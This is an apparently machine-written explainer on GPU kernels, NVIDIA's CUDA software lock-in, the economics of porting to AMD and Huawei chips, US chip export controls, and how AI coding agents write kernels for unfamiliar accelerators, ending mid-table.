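# AI-written kernels, NVIDIA's CUDA lock-in and chip export controls

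## What kernels, CUDA and chip export controls are

Much of the software that makes AI chips run fast works only on NVIDIA's chips, and some government policies depend on that software being hard to replace. AI models have begun to rewrite it for other companies' chips. If they can do this cheaply and well, how would that affect those policies, especially the US limits on chip sales to China?

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that Anthropic's model took about three days to get a new AMD chip working with software, a job that used to take up to 12 months. The three days covered only prompt processing, the stage in which a language model reads the user's text before it answers, and only for one language model. That could be a small part of the job or most of it, depending on what the software does.

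### Accelerators and their memory

An accelerator is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen to a few hundred cores. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip, can keep more than 100,000 threads (sequences of instructions) in progress at once. The B200 groups its arithmetic units into 148 small processors, and AMD's rival MI355X has 256. Each of these small processors contains special units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, that multiply whole blocks of numbers in a single instruction.

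Those units matter because most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Taha, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that it took over 83% of the running time when a small version of Meta's Llama language model ran on two B200s. All three work for Modular, which sells a programming language for such chips, but the figure is not surprising.

An accelerator has several layers of memory. The registers are closest to the arithmetic units and are very fast and very small. Shared memory comes next, with roughly 200 kilobytes for each small processor, which a group of threads can use together. Caches follow, and then main memory, which holds 180 gigabytes on a B200 and 288 on an MI355X. Main memory is slow by the chip's standards. It delivers about 8 terabytes a second, while the B200's tensor cores can do about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit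 numbers, or about 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. The arithmetic units sit idle unless the software uses each byte many times.

*HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) defines kernels as small programs that load data, do some work on it and write the results back to memory. Each kernel runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and a model runs a long sequence of kernels to produce an answer.

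### One multiplication, cut into tiles

Multiplying two square matrices, A and B, with n = 4,096 rows and columns each, produces a matrix C of the same size. Each entry of C comes from multiplying the numbers in one row of A by the matching numbers in one column of B and adding the 4,096 results. The full calculation takes 2n³ operations, about 137 billion, which a B200 at peak speed would finish in about 0.06 milliseconds.

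In the simplest kernel, each thread computes one entry of C. It reads a row of A and a column of B from main memory, 2n numbers in all, and adds up the products. Since C has n² entries, the threads read 2n³ numbers in total. At two bytes per number that is 275 gigabytes, although A and B together occupy only 67 megabytes, because the kernel fetches every number 4,096 times. At 8 terabytes a second this takes 34 milliseconds, more than 500 times as long as the arithmetic. In practice caches handle some of the repeated reads, but AMD's *Tiling and reuse* explains that large matrices soon overflow them.

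Tiling removes most of the waste. The programmer cuts C into square tiles with t entries on a side and assigns a group of threads to each tile. The group then works like this:

1. It copies one t-by-t block of A and one of B from main memory into shared memory.
2. Every thread does all the multiplications that these two blocks allow and adds the results to a running total.
3. The group moves along to the next pair of blocks, and writes the totals to C when it reaches the end.

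Each number loaded into shared memory now serves t threads instead of one, so the traffic falls from 2n³ to 2n³/t. With t = 16, the size in AMD's example code, the traffic drops from 275 gigabytes to 17. With t = 256, it drops to about one gigabyte. The number of multiplications stays the same.

Programmers can apply the same technique to registers, by having each thread compute a four-by-four patch of C from numbers it keeps in its own registers. Larger tiles reduce memory traffic more, but the space for them is limited and varies from chip to chip.

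NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* gives measurements from the V100, now an old chip. In one matrix multiplication, tiling raised the transfer rate of useful data from 119.9 to 195.5 gigabytes a second. A close variant, in which A multiplies its own transpose, started at 12.8 because neighbouring threads read from addresses far apart, wasting most of each fetched chunk. Tiling raised the rate to 140.2, and adding an empty column to the tile in shared memory raised it to 199.4. Shared memory consists of 32 banks, each of which handles one request at a time, and without the empty column all 32 threads in a group were writing to the same bank. Changing where the numbers sat in memory made this second multiplication nearly sixteen times faster.

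On current chips the gap between a naive kernel and a good one is far wider. Taha and colleagues wrote a four-line kernel that reached 5 trillion operations a second on a B200, against 1,763 trillion for NVIDIA's own library. Nobody would run a commercial service on the four-line version, so the gap between a competent kernel and an excellent one is a better guide to the practical benefit. *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a tutorial for Google's JAX programming framework, starts from a short kernel that already uses tiles and tensor cores. Its utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that it achieves, is 37.6%. Six successive changes raise that to 69.4%, a little above the 63.4% of NVIDIA's library. For an owner of thousands of chips, that increase from 37.6% to 69.4% is worth almost as much as buying the same number again. The tutorial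 warns that such figures vary with the input values, which makes them hard to compare across sources.

### Why kernels do not travel well

A kernel written for one NVIDIA chip can perform poorly even on another NVIDIA chip. *SGEMM CUDA*, a public code repository, documents a matrix-multiplication kernel for the A6000, a workstation card, that was improved in ten steps from 1.3% to 93.7% of the speed of NVIDIA's library. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a programmer's worklog, tries the same algorithm on the H100, a data-centre chip of the next generation, where it reaches about 4% of the library's speed. The comparison is a little unfair because the library uses tensor cores and the old algorithm does not. Still, a kernel without tensor cores could nearly match the library on the A6000, which is not possible on the H100. Rewriting the kernel around the H100's tensor-core instructions made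 it about ten times as fast, and further work made it faster than the library.

Kernels face a more basic obstacle when moved between manufacturers, because a compiled CUDA program consists of NVIDIA machine instructions, which an AMD or Huawei chip cannot execute. Translating the source code helps only where the other chip has equivalent features. *AMD GPUs go brrr* (Hu, Wadsworth and Arora) lists features of NVIDIA's recent chips that AMD's MI355X lacks, including a dedicated unit for moving tiles out of main memory and instructions that multiply large blocks in the background. A kernel built around those features needs a new design for the MI355X.

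Where translation does work, the result is often slow. NVIDIA chips run threads in lockstep groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre chips in groups of 64, so a kernel with the number 32 written into it will probably need tuning. The fastest NVIDIA kernels also usually split their threads into some that only fetch data and others that only multiply, and the chip can reassign spare registers from the fetching threads to the multiplying ones. AMD's chips divide the registers in fixed shares, so registers sit unused in the fetching threads. The kernel then has to work on smaller tiles, which means it does less computation with each byte it fetches. When Hu and colleagues tried this design on AMD's MI355X, it reached only about 80% of the speed of their best kernel, in which all the threads alternate between fetching and multiplying. That best kernel was slightly faster than a tuned NVIDIA kernel on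 a B200.

That last result points to software as the cause of the gap, at least for matrix multiplication, because the two chips have similar specifications and the right kernel reached speeds the hardware already allowed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and AMD, found something similar in whole training jobs. The team trained the recommendation models behind Meta's products on the MI350X, a lower-power version of the MI355X. Better kernels, together with changes to the models themselves, gave up to 1.5 times the throughput of a direct port from NVIDIA.

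### The software stack

Few AI developers write kernels. They write Python, usually with PyTorch, an open-source framework in which multiplying two matrices takes one short line. PyTorch passes the request to a library of ready-made kernels. On NVIDIA chips the main one for matrix multiplication is cuBLAS, the library in the comparisons above, and cuDNN covers other operations common in neural networks. If the libraries have nothing suitable, somebody has to write a new kernel. They can use C++ with extensions for the chip, or a tool such as Triton, which generates kernels from simpler Python-like code, usually at some loss of speed. A compiler turns the result into instructions for the chip. Programmers who want the last few per cent of speed, or a feature that the C++ layer does not expose, write something close to those instructions by hand.

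CUDA is NVIDIA's name for its whole platform below PyTorch: the language, compiler, libraries and tools. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, and Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend accelerators is CANN.

| Layer | NVIDIA | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch_npu add-on, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
| Ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLAS, AITER | libraries in CANN |
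| Language and compiler | CUDA C++, NVCC | HIP C++, HIPCC | tools in CANN |
| Platform | CUDA | ROCm | CANN |
| Chips | H100, B200 | MI350X, MI355X | Ascend 910B, 910C |

AMD modelled its kernel language, HIP, closely on CUDA C++, and supplies tools that convert one into the other. Huawei works at the framework level, with an add-on called torch_npu that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on its Ascend chips. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that this add-on lowers the biggest single barrier to switching, since developers can keep the framework they know. That is right about the code developers see, but Ascend may not have a good kernel for every operation that code calls, and one very slow operation can slow down the whole model.

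### How CUDA became the default

Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming Guide* is dated 23 June 2007. At the time, scientists computed on ordinary processors, and graphics chips were for video games. CUDA let programmers use a graphics chip for general arithmetic by writing in a language close to C, which many already knew.

A new computing platform struggles to attract users without software, or developers without users. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes how NVIDIA overcame this problem. The company made CUDA work on its gaming cards, which many people had bought anyway. It gave the software away, though it kept the source code closed, and sent engineers to help researchers port their algorithms to CUDA. In 2012 a team used CUDA on NVIDIA cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. NVIDIA then released cuDNN and other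 libraries that let researchers work without writing kernels.

PyTorch, which Meta released in 2017, was built on this base. McMahon writes that its developers still tune new operations for CUDA first and that the standard installation is configured for NVIDIA chips. Developers optimise for the chips most people have, which adds to the stock of fast code for those chips and gives the next buyer a reason to choose them. CUDA runs only on NVIDIA hardware, so a buyer who switches to other chips has to rebuild or replace that code. Bruegel puts NVIDIA's margins on chips at 70 to 80% and attributes them to this cycle, though the quality of the chips surely contributes too.

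### Export controls and compute governance

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, to slow China's progress in military and other advanced uses of AI. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Chinese developers who cannot get the NVIDIA chips they want turn to domestic ones, chiefly Huawei's, and Bruegel counts the controls among the reasons why Huawei has a captive market at home. A Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips loses NVIDIA's CUDA software as well as its hardware, so the controls set it back by more than the difference between the chips. If an AI model can write the missing kernels, the software disadvantage shrinks, but the hardware difference remains.

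Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and computing power it needs. Export controls are its best-known instrument. Chips are easier to oversee than trained models or code, which anyone can copy in secret, because chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies. Developers also need a great many of them. Meta, for example, trains its recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. A government can license the sale of chips, track where they go, or require developers to report any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. Tracking is simpler while one company dominates, and by Bruegel's figures NVIDIA accounts for roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. Many of these rules use the number of chips, or their peak speed, to estimate what a developer can do with them. That is only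 a rough guide, because six changes to one kernel can nearly double the work a chip gets through.

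## What it costs to leave CUDA

A buyer who leaves NVIDIA pays once to replace the CUDA software, and then pays again every year if the replacement runs more slowly. The one-off cost depends on how much software the buyer has to replace, which may be almost nothing for a company that runs a popular open-source model through PyTorch but is a lot for one that has written its own kernels for ten years.

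### The parts of the lock-in

| Part | Who usually pays to replace it | Could an AI model write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned kernels | The chip maker for common operations, the buyer for its own | Yes |
| Libraries | The chip maker | Yes, but someone has to maintain them |
| Communication between chips | The chip maker | Yes, but testing it takes a large cluster |
| Debugging and profiling tools | The chip maker | Mostly, given the maker's knowledge of the chip |
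| Automated tests | The chip maker and open-source projects | The tests, but not the machines to run them on |
| In-house code | The buyer | Yes |
| Trained staff | The buyer, sometimes with the chip maker's help | No |
| Licence terms | Whoever does the port carries the legal risk | No |

Kernels and libraries get most of the attention because they take so much work. *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, a Wired column, describes a day spent trying CUDA, in which a matrix multiplication took more than 50 lines, compared with three in PyTorch. A rival has to pay for this work before it can sell many chips. McMahon notes that developers who leave CUDA often find less mature libraries, or none. The rival can spread the cost across its customers, since they can all use the same good kernel from a shared library.

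Communication software matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. Some faults appear only at that scale, so AI-written code still has to be tested on a large cluster. Inference usually needs far fewer chips per model. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip startup, told Business Insider that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. Choy sells a competing chip, and CUDA surely still matters somewhat in inference, but the lock-in is probably weaker there than in training.

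A profiler records where a kernel spends its time, such as how long the arithmetic units wait for data. Without one, anyone tuning a kernel is mostly guessing, including a coding agent (an AI model that writes code, runs it and tries again). Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to NVIDIA and has since left the company, argues in the same article that agents could therefore strengthen NVIDIA's position. His reasoning is that agents write code so quickly that checking it becomes the bottleneck, and CUDA has the best tools for checking.

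Tests are a less obvious part of the lock-in. PyTorch changes constantly, and its developers run automated tests to catch changes that break something. Huawei keeps its PyTorch add-on outside the main code, and a Huawei engineer whom McMahon cites said that such add-ons are unstable because nobody automatically tests PyTorch's changes against them. A model could write the missing tests in an afternoon, but running them on every change requires a supply of the right chips and the agreement of PyTorch's maintainers.

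Companies have built millions of lines of code and many internal routines around CUDA. A buyer that switches chips is responsible for porting this in-house code, because an outside chip maker cannot rewrite code it cannot see. Chip makers have traditionally helped by sending engineers, as Huawei has done at Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to rework their CUDA-based training code. A coding agent could do much of this work at a fraction of the cost, and the customer could keep its code private.

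Staff are harder to replace. Engineers who know CUDA also know which errors to ignore, and they can search years of forum posts when they get stuck. Chip makers try to buy this familiarity. Amazon put $110 million into university research on Trainium, its own training chip, though the industry analyst Karl Freund (Freund) thinks it could have spent the money better on NVIDIA hardware.

### When leaving pays

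Suppose a buyer spends S dollars a year on NVIDIA chips. Another company's chip costs p times as much as NVIDIA's and gets through t times as much work. The buyer needs 1/t of the new chips to replace each NVIDIA chip, so the same work now costs S × p/t. The yearly saving is

S(1 − p/t)

and the buyer has to set this against a one-off porting cost, F. Switching saves nothing at all unless t is larger than p, however cheap the port.

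For a chip at 70% of NVIDIA's price, p = 0.7, the yearly results look like this:

| Relative throughput t | Buyer spending $1 billion | Buyer spending $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | loses $167 million | loses $1.67 million |
| 0.7 | breaks even | breaks even |
| 0.8 | saves $125 million | saves $1.25 million |
| 0.9 | saves $222 million | saves $2.22 million |

If the port costs $5 million, the large buyer recovers that in about two weeks at t = 0.8. The small buyer needs four years, by which time the chips are old, so it stays with NVIDIA. If coding agents cut the cost to $500,000, the small buyer recovers it in five months and switching starts to make sense. That saving matters little to the large buyer, which gains far more from faster kernels, since going from t = 0.8 to t = 0.9 is worth another $97 million a year to it.

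A large buyer will usually pay more to port its code, since it has more of it. But F grows more slowly than S, because a kernel costs the same to write no matter how many chips it runs on.

Meta and AMD raised throughput on the MI350X to as much as 1.5 times that of a direct port. A gain that large would take a buyer from t = 0.6 to t = 0.9, turning a loss of $167 million a year into a saving of $222 million.

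Coding agents may reduce F sooner than they raise t. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, said that agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about ten hours. Chris Lattner, the head of Modular, calls the excitement "very overblown" and says that writing code is a small part of the work and tuning it for production is the hard part. Both statements, reported by The Next Web, can be true, because the ten-hour figure gives a lot of information about F but very little about t.

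The formula leaves out several factors that can change the result. The price ratio p should cover electricity, buildings and networking as well as the chip, and a cheap chip that uses a lot of power may not be cheap to run. F also recurs to some extent, because new models need new kernels. NVIDIA can also cut its prices. At p = 0.7 and t = 0.8, a 12.5% cut eliminates the saving, and NVIDIA's margins leave room for that. A buyer who can credibly threaten to leave may therefore gain from cheap porting even while staying with NVIDIA.

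The biggest omission is uncertainty, which Bruegel lists among the costs of switching, along with code rewrites and the loss of optimised libraries. A buyer has to port a workload to measure t, because specification sheets don't list it. If the small buyer thinks t = 0.6 and t = 0.8 are equally likely, and would return to NVIDIA at 0.6, its expected saving is half of $1.25 million, or $625,000 a year. That is too little to justify spending $5 million on a port, but spending $500,000 would be reasonable. Cheaper porting therefore lets more buyers find out whether the other chip is good enough for them.

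All of this assumes that the buyer can choose NVIDIA chips. A buyer that cannot buy them at all is choosing between the other chip and no chip.

### Amazon's own chips

Amazon had a financial reason to want its cloud customers off NVIDIA. It makes more money when they rent the chips it designs, Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference, than when they rent NVIDIA's. In 2024 Business Insider obtained internal documents about Amazon's progress and described them in a report that Entrepreneur reprinted as *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*.

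Amazon's largest cloud customers used its Trainium chips 0.5% as much as NVIDIA's chips in 2023, and its Inferentia chips 2.7% as much. The documents repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle. One said that the current version of Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA", and that adoption would probably be modest until Neuron came closer to CUDA's capabilities. Customers avoided Amazon's chips even when NVIDIA's were scarce, which delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk.

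According to one document, Meta, Netflix and other companies would not consider Trainium for training while it lacked support for fully sharded data parallel. In this method, each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the other slices from other chips when it needs them. A capable coding agent could plausibly write much of the software for this feature today.

Snowflake, a data company and a large Amazon customer, trained its Arctic language model on NVIDIA chips. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that the company had designed the model around CUDA and that using a different chip risked unexpected results. A failed training run wastes time and money, so a 30% discount on another chip may not be enough for a company that trains one big model a year.

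CUDA was one problem, but some customers also told Amazon that Inferentia was behind NVIDIA's chips in performance and cost efficiency. Even a free port would not have helped them unless better kernels could raise performance enough to justify the price. Amazon's spokesperson disputed this account, saying that use of its chips was growing well and that NVIDIA's share partly reflected a decade of purchases, and added that matching CUDA was not necessarily the goal.

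Trainium later found a very large user in Anthropic. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* predicts that in the near future only two AI laboratories, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, will have hardware and software designed closely together. Anthropic's move fits the arithmetic, since a buyer of this size can afford a large F and gains a great deal from each improvement in t. But Amazon had also invested about $4 billion in Anthropic, and the deal required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips, so the arithmetic may not be the only reason for the move. Williams' *And so it begins* quotes a warning from NetworkWorld that customers who switch to Trainium can end up locked in to Amazon's cloud, the only place it is available.

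### Translating the source code

People were trying to leave CUDA long before AI models could write kernels. The main methods all reduce F but differ in their effect on t.

AMD's method is to translate the source code into HIP, which is so close to CUDA C++ that much of the work is renaming. For example, the CUDA command cudaMalloc, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes hipMalloc. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* describes two HIPIFY tools that do this automatically. The simpler one finds and replaces known names, and works even on code with errors. The more powerful one parses the program as a compiler would, so it needs correct code and an installed copy of CUDA. Either can first scan a project and report how much it can convert. In AMD's example, a 512-line program contains only 15 references that need changing.

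Real projects need further work after the automatic conversion. *Preparing Ginkgo for AMD GPUs* (2020), which describes porting a scientific library, reports that the simpler tool put its changes in the wrong place whenever a kernel's name included a prefix for the part of the program it belonged to. The team wrote a script to repair the output. AMD's training slides, DiRAC's *HIP Porting from CUDA*, warn that HIPIFY does not run the program or check that it is correct, and that developers must convert the build system, the scripts that assemble the finished program, themselves.

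The best figures on how often HIPIFY works come from *CASS* (Heakl, Stahl and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large collection of matching CUDA and HIP programs. HIPIFY failed on about 44% of the CUDA files the team ran through it. Some of those files were model-written and of uneven quality, so the failure rate on a well-maintained project may be lower. On a separate benchmark of 369 tasks, HIPIFY's translations compiled and gave exactly the right output 87% of the time. That rate overstates how well HIPIFY works in general, because the team chose only tasks known to run on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from late 2025, scored 85% on the same tasks.

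The failures matter more than the averages because HIPIFY did worst on the kernels that take the most work to write. It could not translate instructions written in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, or code that assumes groups of 32 threads. It also lacked equivalents for many tensor-core functions, and kernels that relied on them failed to translate or compile. Programmers use these features to get the most out of an NVIDIA chip. Even a successful translation keeps a design that suits NVIDIA's hardware, which can hurt performance on other chips, as the earlier example of the MI355X showed. In its description of HIP, a copy of which is hosted on Ecosyste.ms, AMD tells developers to expect some manual coding and performance tuning.

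Developers also have to retest their code after translating it. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) compared the results of randomly generated programs, including some translated with HIPIFY, on NVIDIA and AMD chips and found numerical inconsistencies.

### Running CUDA programs unchanged

ZLUDA, an open-source project by Andrzej Janik, is meant to make porting unnecessary. A compiled CUDA program calls NVIDIA's software to use the chip, and usually contains its kernels as PTX. ZLUDA replaces NVIDIA's software, intercepts the calls and translates the PTX into code for an AMD chip while the program runs. The user doesn't need the source code, and F falls almost to zero.

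Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* found that many real programs ran on ZLUDA without any work by their developers. ZLUDA did much worse on Heakl and colleagues' benchmark, where it gave correct results for 19% of the tasks when starting from source code and 8% when starting from compiled code. The two tests may have used quite different versions, because Janik had to rebuild the software in between.

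ZLUDA was rebuilt more for financial and legal reasons than technical ones. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* gives the history. Janik began in 2020 with Intel's chips and stopped in 2021. AMD funded a version for its own chips from 2022, withdrew the funding in 2024, and then made Janik redo the code it had paid for. An unnamed sponsor began funding the project later that year, but that funding had also ended by the sixth version in 2026, and ZLUDA was a weekend project again. One person cannot easily keep up with a platform on which NVIDIA employs large teams. ZLUDA's *FAQ* says that the software supports AMD's desktop chips but not its server chips, whose design is too different. A data centre that buys MI355Xs therefore cannot use ZLUDA on them.

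NVIDIA's licence is a further obstacle. The *EULA* (2026), which everyone who installs CUDA must accept, forbids users to decompile or reverse engineer the output of NVIDIA's tools in order to translate it for another company's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) reports that this clause has been in the online licence since 2021 and in the files installed on users' machines since CUDA 11.6. The article adds that developers may still recompile their own source code for other chips.

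That distinction matters for AI models as well. The licence leaves developers the rights to their own applications, so a company that gives an agent its own kernels and asks for AMD versions seems fairly safe. An agent that took apart NVIDIA's cuBLAS library to copy its methods would break a separate ban on reverse engineering the toolkit. A vaguer clause licenses CUDA for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs", which arguably bars a developer from installing CUDA merely to run AMD's more powerful translation tool. It is uncertain how far courts would enforce any of these terms. NVIDIA can also end the licence of anyone who sues it over the toolkit, or stop offering CUDA in a country altogether.

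### Writing for several chips at once

The most successful of the older methods is to write kernels in a language that no chip maker owns. Triton, which OpenAI developed, is the best known. The programmer specifies what to do with each tile of a matrix, and Triton's compiler determines how to arrange the tile in memory, how much shared memory to use and when threads should wait for one another. It does this separately for each type of chip, so the same source code can run on both NVIDIA and AMD chips.

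The programmer leaves some numbers open, such as tile size. Autotuning software tries different values on the actual chip and keeps the fastest. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) explains that autotuning is needed because the same Triton kernel does not run equally well on every chip, and that in practice kernels also need some optimisation by hand.

Triton is now part of the ordinary AI software stack. PyTorch's compiler relies on it, and *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) lists vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, among the systems that use it for important kernels. A buyer whose kernels are in Triton has a much smaller F than one whose kernels are in CUDA. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, uses a comparable language called TileLang.

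Triton kernels can also be moved to chips that are not GPUs. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers moved 16 of them from GPUs to MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Some kernels relied on behaviour that Triton does not guarantee but that happened to work on GPUs. Small code changes fixed these, and the corrected kernels still worked on GPUs. Other kernels gave different numbers because the two kinds of chip handle inputs of mixed precision differently. Meta accepted a relatively small loss of peak speed in return for much faster development, but the team could not rely on the compiler alone to make the most complicated kernels fast.

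A small loss of speed is worth accepting for a small buyer, but less so for a large one. At p = 0.7 and t = 0.8, each percentage point of throughput is worth about $11 million a year to the buyer spending $1 billion, enough to pay for a sizeable team of kernel engineers. *Introduction to Gluon*, part of Triton's documentation, says that hand-tuned low-level code can outperform Triton's compiler and that users can then do little to close the gap. The project therefore offers Gluon, a lower-level language that lets programmers control memory layout and use features specific to one type of chip. Gluon kernels can recover the lost speed, but a kernel that depends on one chip's features needs rewriting for the next.

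## How an AI model writes a kernel for a chip it has seen little code for

The older ways of leaving CUDA either result in slower code or require someone to rewrite the fastest kernels for each new chip. Coding agents can now do much of that rewriting, but they do it best for NVIDIA's chips, because the public code that models learn from contains a lot of CUDA and very little kernel code for other chips. Most of the methods in this section try to make up for that shortage, for example by giving the model better documentation or an easier language to write in.

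### Generate, test, profile, revise

An agent that ports a kernel works much as an engineer would. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026), in *KForge*, describe a system from the company Gimlet Labs that follows a fairly typical sequence:

1. The developer specifies the operation with a reference implementation, usually a few lines of PyTorch whose output counts as correct. An existing CUDA kernel can go in too.
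2. The model receives instructions for the target chip, often with documentation and a worked example, and writes a kernel.
3. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the model, compiles the kernel, runs it on test inputs and compares the output with the reference.
4. If something fails, the model sees the error and tries again.
5. Once a version is correct, a profiler measures where the time goes and the model revises the kernel to remove the worst delay.
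6. The harness keeps the fastest correct version and stops when the budget runs out.

Profilers produce a lot of output, most of it irrelevant, so Sereda and colleagues use a separate agent to read it and pass on one recommendation each round.

Feedback matters more than the number of attempts. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on writing Triton kernels for 210 operations on an NVIDIA A100. The model got 41% right in one attempt, and 57% when it had five independent attempts at each. When it could run its code, read the errors and decide what to try next, it got 87% right. It got only about 60% right when a fixed routine fed it the error messages, so the freedom to investigate probably helped a good deal, although the two set-ups differed in other ways too.

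### Softmax on two chips

Softmax is a good example of what has to change between chips, because the mathematics is short. It turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and language models use it to decide how much weight to give each earlier word. If m is the largest number in the row, then

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m)

Subtracting m leaves the result unchanged but stops the exponentials from growing too large for the chip's number format. A kernel has to find m, add up the exponentials and divide each one by the sum.

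A typical CUDA kernel gives each row to a group of, say, 256 threads. Each thread reads every 256th number from main memory and keeps the largest. The threads then compare their results, partly through shared memory, and wait at a barrier so that none reads a value before another has written it. They add up the exponentials in the same way. If the row length doesn't divide by 256, an "if" statement keeps the spare threads from reading past the end.

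Each core of Huawei's Ascend 910B has a vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers, a separate unit for matrix multiplication, and engines that only move data. These all run at the same time, and the programmer has to coordinate them. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a softmax kernel for this chip that divides the rows among 32 cores and cuts each row into tiles of at most 4,096 numbers. The kernel goes through each row's tiles three times, first to find the row's largest number, then to add up the exponentials, and finally to divide by that sum and write the result.

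Several things that CUDA programmers can leave to the hardware now need code of their own:

- **Memory.** The kernel has to reserve space in a small on-chip buffer, copy each tile in, compute, and copy the result out.
- **Synchronisation.** When a tile arrives, the kernel puts it in a queue, and the vector unit takes it from there. A queue with room for two tiles lets the next one load while the vector unit works on the current one.
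- **Alignment.** Data must enter the buffer in multiples of 32 bytes. In a row of 10,001 numbers of four bytes each, the last tile has 1,809 numbers, or 7,236 bytes. The kernel has to pad it with seven extra numbers, and if those are zeros that it forgets to exclude, they add to the sum and every output is wrong.
- **Planning.** A second program, on the ordinary processor, chooses the tile sizes and the number of cores. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training DeepSeek's models on Ascend 910C chips, lists this split among the main differences from CUDA.

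These details are easy to get wrong. The softmax example divides the number of rows by 32 and rounds down, so with 100 rows each core would process three rows and the last four would get no result. Testing with 128 rows would not reveal the problem.

The algorithm itself carries over more easily. Reading each row three times is wasteful, and a well-known trick combines the search for m with the sum. The kernel keeps a running maximum m and a running sum s, and when it meets a new number x it updates both:

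m′ = max(m, x)

s′ = s · e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′)

The kernel now reads the row twice and writes it once, instead of reading it three times and writing it once, which cuts memory traffic by a quarter. Sereda and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 using this kind of single-pass calculation in kernels for an Intel chip. This is also a reason to show the model a CUDA kernel even when the target isn't an NVIDIA chip. In *KForge*, an earlier paper, Sereda and St. John (2025) found that reference code for one type of chip substantially improved the code a model wrote for another.

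### The shortage of code

Wen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced correct kernels only 13% of the time when asked to write directly in AscendC, Huawei's C++-based kernel language. They blame both the scarcity of public AscendC code and the difficulty of the language, and these two causes are hard to separate.

Zang and colleagues' results help a little because they kept the language the same across chips. They had agents write 110 operations in Triton for NVIDIA chips and five other platforms, including those of the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Code harness, got between 83% and 96% right on every platform, so a strong model writing in a familiar language lost little accuracy on an unfamiliar chip. Weaker models were less dependable. GLM-5.0, in a harness made for kernel work, fell from 87% on NVIDIA to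 25% on Iluvatar CoreX.

Speed carried over less reliably. On a platform that Zang and colleagues keep anonymous, the correct kernels from Claude Opus 4.6 ran at 0.18 times the speed of the platform's own versions, compared with 0.86 times on NVIDIA. Some failures came from the chip makers' software rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. Moore Threads' software repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and Iluvatar CoreX's compiler sometimes hung or crashed. Only the chip maker can fix such faults, though better training data would help a model avoid them.

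Developers have tried supplying the missing knowledge about Ascend with the task. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes a system that gives its agents structured notes on the chip, with adventurous agents writing first drafts and more cautious ones refining them. On 54 operations on the 910B, it improved results by 26% while using 8.4% of the tokens of a single-agent approach. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a searchable collection from Huawei's documentation, its toolkit's header files and public kernel code. Their system scored 71.39 on 53 operations from CANN Bench, a test for Ascend kernels, 11.6% and 17.2% better than two established methods that improve code by trial and error.

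Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's memory can hold only what the agent has tried, and that it rarely tries a mechanism it hasn't encountered. This seems right, because an agent that hasn't learned that a queue can hold two tiles could rewrite its softmax kernel fifty times without overlapping the loading with the arithmetic.

### Four ways to write for an unfamiliar chip

Developers can also change what the model writes. The main options run from a simplified language down to something close to machine code.

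| Source | What the model writes | Chips | Tasks | Models | Correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A simplified language, then AscendC | Ascend 910B2 | 52 single operations | Not stated | 90% | 46% at least matched PyTorch |
| Sereda and colleagues | Triton | Intel Arc B580 | 37 matrix multiplications with further steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 5.13 times PyTorch on average |
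| Nie and colleagues | Assembly | PLENA, AMD NPU, Coral NPU | 15 to 22 per chip, in five sizes | GPT-5.2 and three others | 56%, 17% and 47% for GPT-5.2 | 0.22 to 7.93 times the compiler |
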